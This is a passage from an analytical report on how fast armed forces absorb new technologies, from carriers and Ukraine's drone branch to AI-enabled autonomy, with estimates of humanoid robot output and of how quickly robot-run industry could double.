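The US Navy thus needed about 22 years to get from its first carrier to a mature way of fighting with many of them. Much of the early progress came from better deck work. Captain Joseph Reeves, who took command of the carrier's squadrons in October 1925, pushed *Langley*'s crew to launch and land planes faster. The crew began parking planes on the deck instead of taking each one below after landing, and built a barrier to protect the parked planes from bad landings. By April 1928 *Langley*, which had once kept six planes in the air, was carrying 42.

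The Navy's leaders saw what carriers could do long before they reorganised the fleet around them. Official reports on the exercises, including a mock attack on Pearl Harbor in 1932, emphasised the operational shortcomings. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King still warned against using carriers for sustained strikes. Jones defends these officers, who had limited budgets and little evidence about the next war. The argument ended in December 1941, when Japan's attack wrecked the American battleships.

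War then exposed problems that twenty years of exercises had not revealed or solved. In late 1942, carriers near Guadalcanal operated alone or in loose pairs, with improvised communications and unreliable control of their fighters. Japan sank two of them, *Wasp* and *Hornet*, and badly damaged *Enterprise*. Navy staff circulated the lessons in March 1943, and commanders in the Pacific turned them into common procedures within about a year. New ships and better radar and radios also arrived in 1943, so the improvement wasn't all due to doctrine.

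Britain invented the carrier but fell behind. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at using battleships and at first saw carriers mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for those battleships. Horowitz adds that the Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. In 2018 he judged that China, after two decades of work, was only beginning to become competent. China has since commissioned two more carriers.

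The country with the strongest armed forces can therefore find a lead in technology hardest to use, because it has the most to reorganise. Germany gained on Britain after 1906 partly because the new dreadnought battleships made older fleets obsolete, and Germany had less to replace. If a powerful air force spends two extra years arguing about whether drones should replace its pilots, its lag in the formula for the window of superiority grows by 24 months. A rival that avoids this delay could cancel a two-year lead in AI. The rival may not need to copy the innovation at all, since most countries have responded to aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

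### Ukraine's drone branch

Ukraine reorganised much faster than the interwar navies did. Volunteers and ordinary units were already flying small drones when Russia invaded in February 2022, and in early 2023 the army began forming attack drone companies. President Zelensky ordered the creation of a separate branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, in February 2024, and it had a commander by June. Its leaders now claim that the branch has about 2 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and causes roughly a third of Russian losses, though outsiders can't easily check the share of losses.

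The new branch had several advantages that fit Horowitz's theory. Drones were cheap, and civilian industry already made the parts. The army was growing quickly, so a drone unit didn't have to take another unit's place, and its pilots didn't threaten a powerful group of officers the way carrier pilots had threatened the battleship admirals. Daily combat also tested every method harshly.

Ukraine took about 28 months from Russia's 2022 invasion to set up a working drone branch, and the US Navy took about 26 months from Pearl Harbor to form Task Force 58. These cases suggest that a force under attack can reorganise around a new weapon in a little over two years if it has already been experimenting. The Navy had twenty years of exercises to draw on, and Ukrainian volunteers had used drones against Russian-backed forces since 2014. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, and both are well-remembered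 successes.

Russia copied the idea, setting up a specialist drone centre called Rubikon in 2024. It had its own Unmanned Systems Forces by November 2025, about 21 months after Zelensky's order. Rubikon was already hunting Ukrainian drone crews before then, so Ukraine's organisational lead was probably shorter than 21 months.

### Electricity and the 2050s

Carriers are a single kind of weapon, but AI may spread through armed forces more like electricity, which has many military uses. Economists call electricity a *general-purpose technology* because it keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere and needs other inventions to reach its full value. For instance, replacing a factory's steam engine with one electric motor saved little. The large gains came when factories gave each machine its own motor and changed their layout.

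Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue in *Engines of Power* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity change armed forces in three ways. The effects are spread across many modest improvements, from searchlights to radios. Some are indirect, such as more productive factories. The largest arrive late, after armed forces have trained specialists and reorganised.

| Electrical innovation | First military version | Widespread military use |
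|---|---|---|
| Radio, British navy | 1900 | 1914 |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916 to 1918 | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing of naval guns | early 1870s | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |

The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. Captains disliked it because it let officials on land give orders to ships at sea.

Ding and Dafoe also think that a country with a strong civilian industry in the technology gains more military benefit from it. They compare Britain with Russia before the First World War. Russia's military sponsored research and trained specialists, but the country had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts. In 1914 one of the two main Russian armies at the Battle of Tannenberg had only 25 telephones, and German forces could read its radio messages. Russia lagged far behind Britain in military communications,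 yet its submarines were close to the best foreign ones. A general weakness in Russia's economy or officer corps should have held back submarines as well, so Ding and Dafoe blame the lag in communications on the weak electrical industry.

From this they infer that AI's largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s, about four decades after the machine learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s. They admit that one historical case proves little and that countries may now adopt technologies faster. They also wrote before chatbots became popular. The US military's Maven system already has over 100,000 users.

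The date also depends on whether a forecaster counts the spread of a technology across whole armed forces, which the four-decade figure describes, or one important use, which might be all a leader needs. Britain began serious work on radar in 1935 and relied on it in the Battle of Britain five years later, although the discovery behind it dated from 1888. Much of that success came from organisation, with operators telephoning their sightings to control rooms that directed the fighters. Five years is a better guide than forty to how soon one well-chosen application could matter, at least when a country expects to be attacked.

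The argument about industry is probably more useful than the date. Horowitz, in *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, expects civilian development to spread AI quickly and limit the advantage of being first. Ding and Dafoe reply that buying or copying a technology is much easier than using it throughout an armed force. If they are right, a rival that stole the leader's best model would still lack the engineers to adapt it for thousands of uses, and so would field it later. But China has a large AI industry of its own, so this difficulty protects an American lead less than Britain's industry protected Britain against Russia.

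### Could autonomous weapons skip training?

An autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a person directing it, might avoid much of this delay. Each fighter pilot needs two years of training, and that skill is lost when the pilot dies. A program needs to be trained only once, and technicians can then load it onto every aircraft. Its performance doesn't decline from fatigue or lack of practice, and technicians can send a correction to every copy overnight.

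In August 2020 a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It had practised billions of times. But the simulation gave it the exact position of its opponent, which a real aircraft wouldn't have. It took another three years, until September 2023, for an AI-controlled jet to fly practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots on board. Today's AI could presumably move from simulation to real aircraft faster, but the real flights would still take time.

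How much time autonomy saves depends on the critical path. Suppose a country buys drones that take two months to arrive, and operators take a two-month course while they wait. The new unit then trains together for three months, so it is ready after five. If the drones fly themselves, nobody needs the course, but the drones still take two months to arrive, so the unit is ready no sooner unless autonomy also shortens the joint training. For the invented missile, removing all training would cut the lag from 30 months to 26.

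Autonomy would help much more where skilled people are the scarcest resource, as they are in fighter squadrons. An air force with autonomous aircraft could replace its losses as fast as factories could build more. Autonomy could also help a little now, because a drone that steers itself for the last few hundred metres, as some already do, needs a less skilled pilot.

#### Commanders have to trust it

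A commander who doesn't trust a weapon will keep it out of the plan or restrict it so heavily that it is nearly useless. Horowitz says trust depends partly on whether a technology is easy to use and behaves in predictable, explainable ways. AI can fail outside the conditions it was trained in, and enemies can manipulate it, according to an essay from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. AI has improved since, but an enemy will still look for cases that the designers missed.

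Misplaced trust in the highly automated Patriot air-defence system led to friendly-fire deaths in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Soldiers fired on the Tornado because the system had classified it as a missile, and they had about a minute to decide. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Army's response, concluded that automated weapons need crews with more expertise, because people have to notice the rare cases when the machine is wrong.

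#### Human units have to work with it

Infantry need to know where friendly drones will fly, when to stay under cover and how to call off an attack. Pilots need to predict what a drone beside them will do when it loses its radio link. They learn this by practising together, and even a drone that flies perfectly may still make them nervous. Each software update can change how a drone behaves, so a force that updates its drones every week may have to choose between the best version and the one its soldiers understand.

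AI could reduce that burden by testing each update against the behaviour that soldiers expect, or by explaining the changes in a short briefing. If both sides' units become mostly autonomous, fewer people will need to adapt. That shift would require much more reorganisation than buying some autonomous drones, and Horowitz's theory suggests that established forces would resist it.

#### Rules on the use of force

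A Pentagon directive reissued in January 2023 required autonomous weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials had to review most new types before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary could waive the review in urgent cases. Commanders must also follow the laws of war, which require them to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

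These delays come from decisions, so a government could remove many of them in days, much as it can with permits. But one serious mistake could bring the restrictions back. Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) warns that "autonomy absent accountability erodes trust", and soldiers may refuse to rely on a weapon if nobody is held responsible for its errors.

#### Somebody has to repair it

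Pilots are a small share of the people needed to keep an aircraft flying. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator drone in the air around the clock. Most of them launched it, repaired it, ran its communications or studied its video. Software can now do much of the video work, but mechanics still have to change engines and load weapons.

A new technology can need many people to maintain it. Britain set up the Royal Electrical and Mechanical Engineers in 1942 to maintain its army's equipment, and the corps had 158,000 members by May 1945, according to Ding and Dafoe. An AI that guided inexperienced mechanics through each repair could shorten their training considerably. Small drones that fly only once avoid most of the problem because nobody has to repair them.

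#### Nobody knows how it will fight

A program can practise only against the enemy that its designers imagine. American carrier exercises before 1941 had the same limitation. They taught officers to strike first but didn't produce a reliable way for several carriers to defend themselves together. A modern simulation could explore far more situations than a yearly exercise and might well have found that problem sooner, but it would still have needed good estimates of how Japanese pilots would attack.

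Copying a skill also copies its faults. Suppose an enemy decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling any one crew or drone. It will probably fool about ten of 100 crews who react independently. But 100 drones running the same program in the same situation may all react alike, which would mean a 10 per cent chance that the decoy fools all of them and a 90 per cent chance that it fools none. An enemy that finds such a decoy will use it everywhere until the designers fix the program. They may need only a night to write the fix, but they first have to learn why the drones failed, and a drone that crashed behind enemy lines may not have sent back the data.

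## How many robots could ordinary industry build in the first three years?

Robots that could do most manual work would ease the shortage of mechanics and factory staff, but companies would first have to build them. In an Epoch AI report, Denain and Rivière estimate how fast companies could do this if robots suddenly became good enough for most manual jobs, so that demand was almost unlimited and money was no obstacle. They assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers still run the factories.

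### Current output

The report covers five kinds of robot. The doubling times describe the trend from 2022 to 2025, and the last column converts them into yearly growth.

| Robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4-fold |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3-fold |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09-fold |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22-fold |
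| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29-fold |

Quadrupeds, or four-legged robots, mostly do inspection, security and surveillance work. Basic Chinese models now cost about $1,600. Most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners, so the 33 million figure is a poor guide to how many useful factory machines industry could make.

Robotic arms already do much of the work in car and electronics plants. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. This newest count is slightly higher than Denain and Rivière's. The federation, an industry body, forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would be growth of only about 7 per cent a year from 2026.

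### Why the humanoid trend is unreliable

If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 16 million in 2030. Market researchers' forecasts for that year are far lower. IDC (2026) forecasts just over 510,000, and Bank of America forecasts 1.2 million, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026).

Denain and Rivière themselves distrust the trend, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is much easier than growing from 500,000 to a million. The starting point is also uncertain. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* matches their figure, but the research firm Omdia counted just over 13,000, according to Fortune (2026), and the International Federation of Robotics counted about 7,000. The federation's figure covers only robots taller than 140 cm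 for commercial and professional use, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), so it presumably misses many of the small models popular for shows and research.

Output has grown almost as fast in 2026 as the trend implied. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of the year, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, and expects more than 50,000 for the whole year. At that rate, output would double in a little over seven months. Another 16,000 or more followed in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). A rival firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the first half, up from 5,100, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

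Few of these robots do work that would help an arms factory. More than 60 per cent of the first half's shipments went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13 per cent went to manufacturing and 5 per cent to warehouses. Most of the third quarter's growth came from robots that serve the public in parks and shops. One Chinese theme park operator expects to have about 1,000 by the end of the year. Carmakers were testing at most a few dozen per plant, the federation's secretary general told Reuters in September. Customers who want a robot for a show may stop buying once the novelty fades, so their orders are a poor guide to how fast output would grow if robots could replace workers.

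### The gears that limit production

An electric motor spins fast with little turning force, but a robot's knee has to move slowly and carry weight. A *reducer* is a set of gears between them that lowers the speed and increases the force. With a 100-to-1 reducer, a motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns a joint 30 times a minute with up to 100 times the force. Each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, depending on its design.

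Robot makers use three main types. Planetary reducers suit joints that carry heavy loads, such as the thighs, and cycloidal reducers are common in elbows. Strain wave reducers, which work by bending a thin flexible gear, are small enough for wrists and fingers. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and 2 million cycloidal ones, and that a fairly basic humanoid needs six of the first and four of the second:

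humanoids per year = parts made per year ÷ parts per robot

planetary: 3,000,000 ÷ 6 = 500,000

cycloidal: 2,000,000 ÷ 4 = 500,000

Current supply therefore limits output to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times what industry made in 2025. Other parts would become scarce later. The middle column comes from Denain and Rivière, and the last column is 10 million divided by the middle one.

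| Part | Humanoids a year that current supply could equip | Growth in supply needed for 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a straight push | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
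| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2-fold |

The estimated limits on sensors, screws and motors are probably too low, because public data on those parts are incomplete. Cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. Even a million humanoids would use less than 0.1 per cent of the cameras the world makes.

These ceilings assume that every part goes into a humanoid, but other buyers need the parts too. Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds suggests that each quadruped uses four planetary reducers. At that rate, the 81,000 quadrupeds built in 2025 would have taken 324,000 reducers, leaving enough for about 446,000 humanoids.

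Better hands would also reduce the number of robots that industry could build. Tesla's current Optimus robot has roughly 50 actuators, the units that drive its joints, in each hand. Denain and Rivière think reducer demand per robot could triple or more if many makers copied this. If a humanoid needed 36 strain wave reducers instead of 12, the current 12 million a year would be enough for only 333,000 robots, and strain wave reducers would become the scarcest type. Robots don't need such hands to move boxes, and better software has let some do precise work with simple grippers, but they might still need better hands to assemble a fuze.

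### How fast the supply of parts could grow

Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need clean rooms. Chinese companies are already investing heavily and accepting lower profits than their Japanese competitors. Based on existing expansion plans, Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double from today's level by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a demand shock could plausibly raise output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million.

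The newest Chinese figures fit the lower estimate. Shipments of strain wave reducers for robots in China could rise from 1.4 million in 2025 to 20.7 million in 2030, according to a consultancy forecast in Global Times' *China updates standards for key robot component amid rising demand* (2026). At 12 per humanoid, that would be enough for about 1.7 million humanoids if no other robots used them.

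Individual companies hope to grow faster. EYOU Robot, a Shanghai company, makes robot joints that combine the motor and reducer. It sold 95,000 in 2025 and expects to ship more than a million in 2026, according to Global Times' *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom* (2026). A million joints would be enough for 25,000 to 50,000 humanoids at 20 to 40 joints each. The forecast comes from the company's brand director, and one company can increase its output tenfold more easily than the whole world can.

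### Floor space and staff

Denain and Rivière base their estimate of factory space on RoboFab, Agility Robotics' plant in Oregon, which covers 70,000 square feet and is meant to make 10,000 humanoids a year. They assume it will make 60 per cent of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to a car factory's 0.1 cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas.

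This calculation depends on a target that Agility's RoboFab hasn't come close to meeting. Agility expected to ship only "hundreds" of robots in 2025, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. The low output may just reflect a lack of orders, and the similar figure for car factories makes the estimate believable.

Denain and Rivière's staffing estimate is weaker. They allow for 40,000 construction workers and another 40,000 to 120,000 people to run the plants, whom companies could train during construction. But RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of plants would need about 786,000. Denain and Rivière expect large plants to need fewer people per robot, but even their highest figure is less than a sixth of that number. The plants that make reducers and sensors would need additional staff.

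### Where output could be by the end of 2030

In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, the shock hits at the end of 2027, when industry is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Recent data support that starting point. Output in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to 64,000 a year, and if it doubled every nine months from there, it would reach about 228,000 a year by the end of 2027.

They estimate the end of 2030 in two ways. The first applies the acceleration seen in past demand shocks, 1.4 to 2.2 times. Doubling every nine months is 2.52-fold growth a year, so three years at the faster rates gives:

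low: 200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 8.8 million

high: 200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million

Denain and Rivière round this to between 10 and 30 million a year. Their second method accounts for the time needed to build factories and expand the supply of reducers, which would take much of 2028. It gives lower figures, which are the ones they rely on.

| Robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible or ambitious | Very hard |
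|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | above 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

These are all yearly rates at the end of 2030, so industry would have built fewer robots than that by then. If humanoid output stayed at 200,000 a year through 2028 and then grew steadily, industry would build about 1.5 to 2.3 million humanoids over the three years in the first case and 3.2 to 5.2 million in the second. Few would exist by the end of 2028, so a country with a one-year capability lead would get little help from them before its rival caught up.

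The lowest range looks safe, because current plans for reducers would nearly support it even without a demand shock. The middle range is more doubtful, because going from 200,000 to 5 to 10 million in two years means growing five- to seven-fold a year, faster than any wartime industry in the table of demand shocks. Averaged over the three years, growth is about three- to four-fold a year, which American tank factories exceeded.

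Industry may also be unable to reach the upper ends of the middle ranges for humanoids and quadrupeds at the same time. Ten million humanoids would need 60 million planetary reducers, and 15 million quadrupeds would need another 60 million. The total is 40 times current output, more than the 30-fold rise that Denain and Rivière consider plausible.

Drone output could rise sooner, as it did in Ukraine. The main limit would probably be propellers and possibly chips.

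Armies might not use the robots in large numbers. In October 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 40 per cent chance that any armed force would send at least 5,000 four-legged robots to a conflict zone before 2031, and a 25 per cent chance that Russia or Ukraine would deploy a million ground robots in a single year by then.

### What the estimate leaves out

AI that managed production better than people do would push the figures up. It could order machine tools for reducers before the shortage appeared, redesign robots to use fewer scarce parts, and guide inexperienced workers through each task. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that this kind of AI-directed human labour will be the first stage of very fast industrial growth. On the path to 5 million humanoids, output grows five-fold a year, so starting four months earlier would raise the final rate to about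 8.5 million if the supply of parts kept up.

Robots that build robots would also raise the figures, but probably late in the three years. On the same path, industry would have made only about 700,000 humanoids by the end of 2029, about 500,000 of them in that year. That might be enough to staff the robot factories, but those factories would probably need only a small share of a large country's workforce anyway. The robots would help more if they could make reducers or put up buildings.

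Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, puts the price of a humanoid at about $100,000 and assumes that it falls by a fifth each time production doubles. Growing from his figure of 10,000 a year to 10 million would take about ten doublings, which would cut the price to around $11,000. At that price, ten million robots would cost $110 billion instead of $1 trillion. Metaculus users gave a 60 per cent chance that someone would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031.

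The date of the shock may be too early. The same users forecast that robots would become able to build a personal computer unaided in February 2030, about six months sooner than they had forecast in June on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*. They forecast that robots would become able to build a small house in August 2032. Each forecast came from only about 20 people. If the shock came later, factories would be larger and there would be more suppliers at the start, so industry would probably build more robots in the first three years.

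The estimate also covers the whole world, so it overstates what any one country could build. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 per cent of humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Smart Analytics Global. Metaculus users expected Chinese companies to ship about two thirds of the world's reducer gears in 2030. An American company with a much better robot design might have to buy its gears from China.

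## How fast could robot factories multiply themselves?

Denain and Rivière assume that people run the robot factories. If robots could do every job in those factories and in the mines, power stations and machine shops that supply them, each generation of robots could help build a larger one. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call this an industrial explosion in a 2025 note for Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They describe the note as rough and shared it for feedback.

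Davidson and Hadshar expect this growth to start after AI has overtaken people at intellectual work, and to go more slowly than AI's progress did. A company that trains a good AI can run millions of copies at once, but a company with a perfect robot would still need years to build millions. They describe three stages, in which AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace those workers, and eventually microscopic machines take over much of the building.

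### People working under AI direction

In the first stage, manual workers wear cameras and microphones. AI systems watch the work, give each person advice in real time and reorganise whole factories using what they learn. This needs no new robots, so it could start as soon as the AI is good enough. Davidson and Hadshar argue that it could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. They multiply three gains:

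better workers × better-run firms × more manual workers = 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, or roughly 10

The first factor comes from studies in which workers three standard deviations above the mean, or about one in 700, produced 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm. To get that gain, AI would have to make an ordinary worker as good as the best of 700, which seems optimistic where speed depends on strength and practice. Raising the average worker by one standard deviation would increase output to about 1.2 times its original level. In the online discussion of the Forethought note, David Manheim objected that the gain could be much larger, because the studies are based on a normal distribution and a few workers may be many times better than the rest. Benjamin Todd replied that most studies he had seen found normally distributed output.

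The second factor is based on differences in productivity between firms. A firm two standard deviations above the mean is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as one at the mean. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain of about 17 per cent in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*. In a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 per cent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder thinks AI could close about a third of that gap, since the rest reflects things like location, pricing and measurement error. Better-educated workers also explain part of the gap, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice.

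The third factor assumes that people who lose office jobs to AI move into manual work. They could double the manual workforce only if at least half of all workers started in other jobs, and if exactly half did, every one of them would have to move. Worldwide, manual workers far outnumber office workers. In a country where 60 of every 100 workers do manual jobs, moving half of the other 40 would raise the manual workforce to 80, about 1.3 times its original size.

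| Gain | Davidson and Hadshar | More cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Better workers | 2 | 1.2 |
| Better-run firms | 3 | 1.2 |
| More manual workers | 2 | 1.3 |
| Together | 12 | 1.9 |

Workers also can't reach the top of this range, a tenfold rise in output, with presses and ovens sized for today's production. The Scranton shell plant was making less than half as many shell bodies as planned, so doubling its output would nearly close the gap. A tenfold rise would need new presses, and waiting for them is one of the delays that AI direction was supposed to avoid.

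### Two estimates of a one-year doubling

In the second stage, robots do the physical work. Robots, machine tools and factories together make all of their own parts, so no single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of this whole collection in two ways, both assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to control the machines.

The first compares what factories produce with what they cost. *Value added* is the value of a factory's output minus the materials and services it buys. Davidson and Hadshar put American manufacturing's value added at $2.6 billion in 2022 and its physical capital at $5.4 billion. Both figures must be in trillions. NAM's *Manufacturing Real GDP Grew in Q4 2022* (2023) gives value added of $2.8 to $2.9 trillion a year for late 2022, and Thomas, in *Annual Report on the U.S. Manufacturing Economy*, gives $2.9 trillion for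 2025. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because the units cancel:

years to double = capital ÷ value added per year = 5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1

This calculation assumes that new factories sit idle until the doubling is complete. If they start producing as soon as they are ready, capital grows by 48 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and doubles in about 17 months (ln 2 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.4 years). If 8 per cent of the capital wears out and needs replacing each year, the doubling time rises to about 21 months.

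Among other adjustments, Davidson and Hadshar consider that value added includes the wages of human workers, whom the robots would have to replace at some cost, but that robot factories could also run day and night. They think the second effect is larger. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less. With the more cautious gains for workers and firms in the table above, which multiply to 1.44, the doubling time would be about 14 months, so a doubling time of about a year doesn't depend much on their optimism about management.

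The second estimate asks how long a robot takes to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock, and is twice as productive as the average person, might do six times as much:

$100,000 ÷ ($40,000 × 6) ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

Davidson and Hadshar think this is too fast, mainly because of the factories. The $100,000 includes a share of the cost of the factory that made the robot, which its owners might spread over ten years. If robots are to double within a year, the owners have to recover that cost in one year, so this part of the price becomes ten times larger. Davidson and Hadshar don't say how large this part is, so this table gives the doubling time for different shares, calculated as the time at which a robot's earnings cover the higher price.

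| Factory's share of the robot's cost | Time to earn the full cost (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 50% | 19 |
| All of it | 24 |

Building faster adds further costs. To double the number of robots in five months, companies would have to build factories in weeks, which now takes one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that these corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, and that replacing expensive human engineers and managers with AI might bring it back to about a year. They trust this method less than the first.

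They are also less sure of a one-year doubling than their summary suggests. Their appendix ends by estimating that the first real doublings would take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

Growth might speed up later, because goods get cheaper as companies make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar guess that robots will double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each and the three after that three months each. There would then be 512 times as many robots after five and a quarter years. This would require every other kind of machine to get cheaper just as quickly.

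Davidson and Hadshar's third stage, nanotechnology, relies on small things being quicker to build than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so they think very small machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Nobody has built such machines that can make the parts of a modern economy, so military planners can't yet predict when they will be available.

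### What every industry buys from every other

Both estimates leave out most of the supply chain. A robot factory can't double unless its suppliers also double their output of steel, electricity and machine tools. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes these suppliers by using *input-output tables*, which record what each industry buys from every other. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points. American war planners then used it to study how quickly industry could remobilise.

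Binder uses the US government's 2017 tables, which cover about 400 industries, together with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns. He assumes that robots and computing power replace every worker and that there is no other new technology. He then uses John von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they made.

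In a hypothetical economy with two industries, each machine in a machine factory makes one new machine a year and uses half a unit of electricity. Each machine in a power station makes half a unit of electricity a year, so every factory machine needs one power station machine to supply it. The pair makes one new machine a year, which is growth of 50 per cent. An economy of 100 machines split this way would have 150 after one year and 225 after two, doubling about every 1.7 years. An even split grows fastest because the factories would run short of electricity if they had more of the machines, and some electricity would go to waste if they had fewer.

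The doubling times below come from the growth rates in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, *Part 1* and *Part 2*.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing, factories keep today's hours | 0.61 | 14 |
| Robots and computers at their estimated cost, today's hours | 0.56 | 15 |
| The same, with factories at emergency hours | 0.79 | 11 |
| Emergency hours, building delays and costlier mining | 0.59 | 14 |
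| The same, but people also consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 |

The doubling time stays under two years even when buildings take six months to become useful. Binder calculates that other rich countries would get similar results. In his main case, a robot costs $30,000 and pays for itself in about six weeks, but its price has a limited effect on growth because robots are a small part of the economy's capital. He says a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing wouldn't affect growth significantly. That seems too strong, since in his own technical work such a rise lengthens the doubling time from 15 months to just over two years at today's operating hours.

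Energy makes a larger difference. Doubling the world's stock of buildings and machines would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, out of roughly 1,500 billion that companies could still extract. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate. Binder finds that an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would take closer to two years than one to double at today's costs. One reason, pointed out by a reader of the Forethought note, is that a solar panel takes about a year to generate the energy used to make it. Better panels could shorten that time.

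Building delays matter more the faster an economy grows, because the materials in a half-built factory could have been producing something else. Binder shows this with an economy that has only one industry. If capital produces a fraction *a* of its own value each year, and new capital takes *L* years to start work, the growth rate *g* has to satisfy:

g = a × e^(−gL)

| Delay before new capital works | Doubling time if a = 0.8 (months) | Doubling time if a = 1.6 (months) |
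|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 |
| 6 months | 14 | 8 |
| 2 years | 22 | 15 |

Making factories twice as productive halves the doubling time when there is no construction delay, but cuts it by only about a third when the delay is two years. Binder also estimates that production methods redesigned for cheap robot labour, including some that American industry used in 1947, could bring the doubling time down to four to eight months. Gains that large require factories that can be built in months.

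### The first doubling is the slow one

All these figures describe an economy that already has the right mix of industries, which no real economy has. The United States makes a lot of consumer goods and services, but not much of the machinery and metal needed to build more factories. The time it takes to change that mix matters more to an army than the eventual growth rate, because a lead in AI would have to turn into weapons in the early years.

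Suppose only 20 of the 100 machines in the invented economy work in pairs, while the other 80 make electricity for homes. Household electricity use stays the same, and all new machines join the 20 that work in pairs.

| Year | New machines per year | Electricity | All machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 45 | 100 |
| 2 | 23 | 51 | 125 |
| 4 | 51 | 65 | 181 |
| 6 | 114 | 97 | 308 |
| 8 | 256 | 168 | 593 |

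Machine production doubles every 1.7 years from the start, but electricity production takes 5.7 years to double for the first time and only 2.5 more to double again. Electricity production takes longer to double because the economy already makes so much electricity for other uses.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, Binder does the same for 71 American industries, looking for the fastest possible growth path that keeps people's consumption at today's level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Utilities, mainly electricity, take longest to double, and Binder treats them as the best single guide to the size of the whole economy.

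| Assumption | Years until utilities double | Until they quadruple |
|---|---|---|
| Today's operating hours | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Emergency hours | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Emergency hours, half-year building delays, half of output reinvested | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Emergency hours, one-year delays, 30% reinvested | 6.7 | more than 10 |

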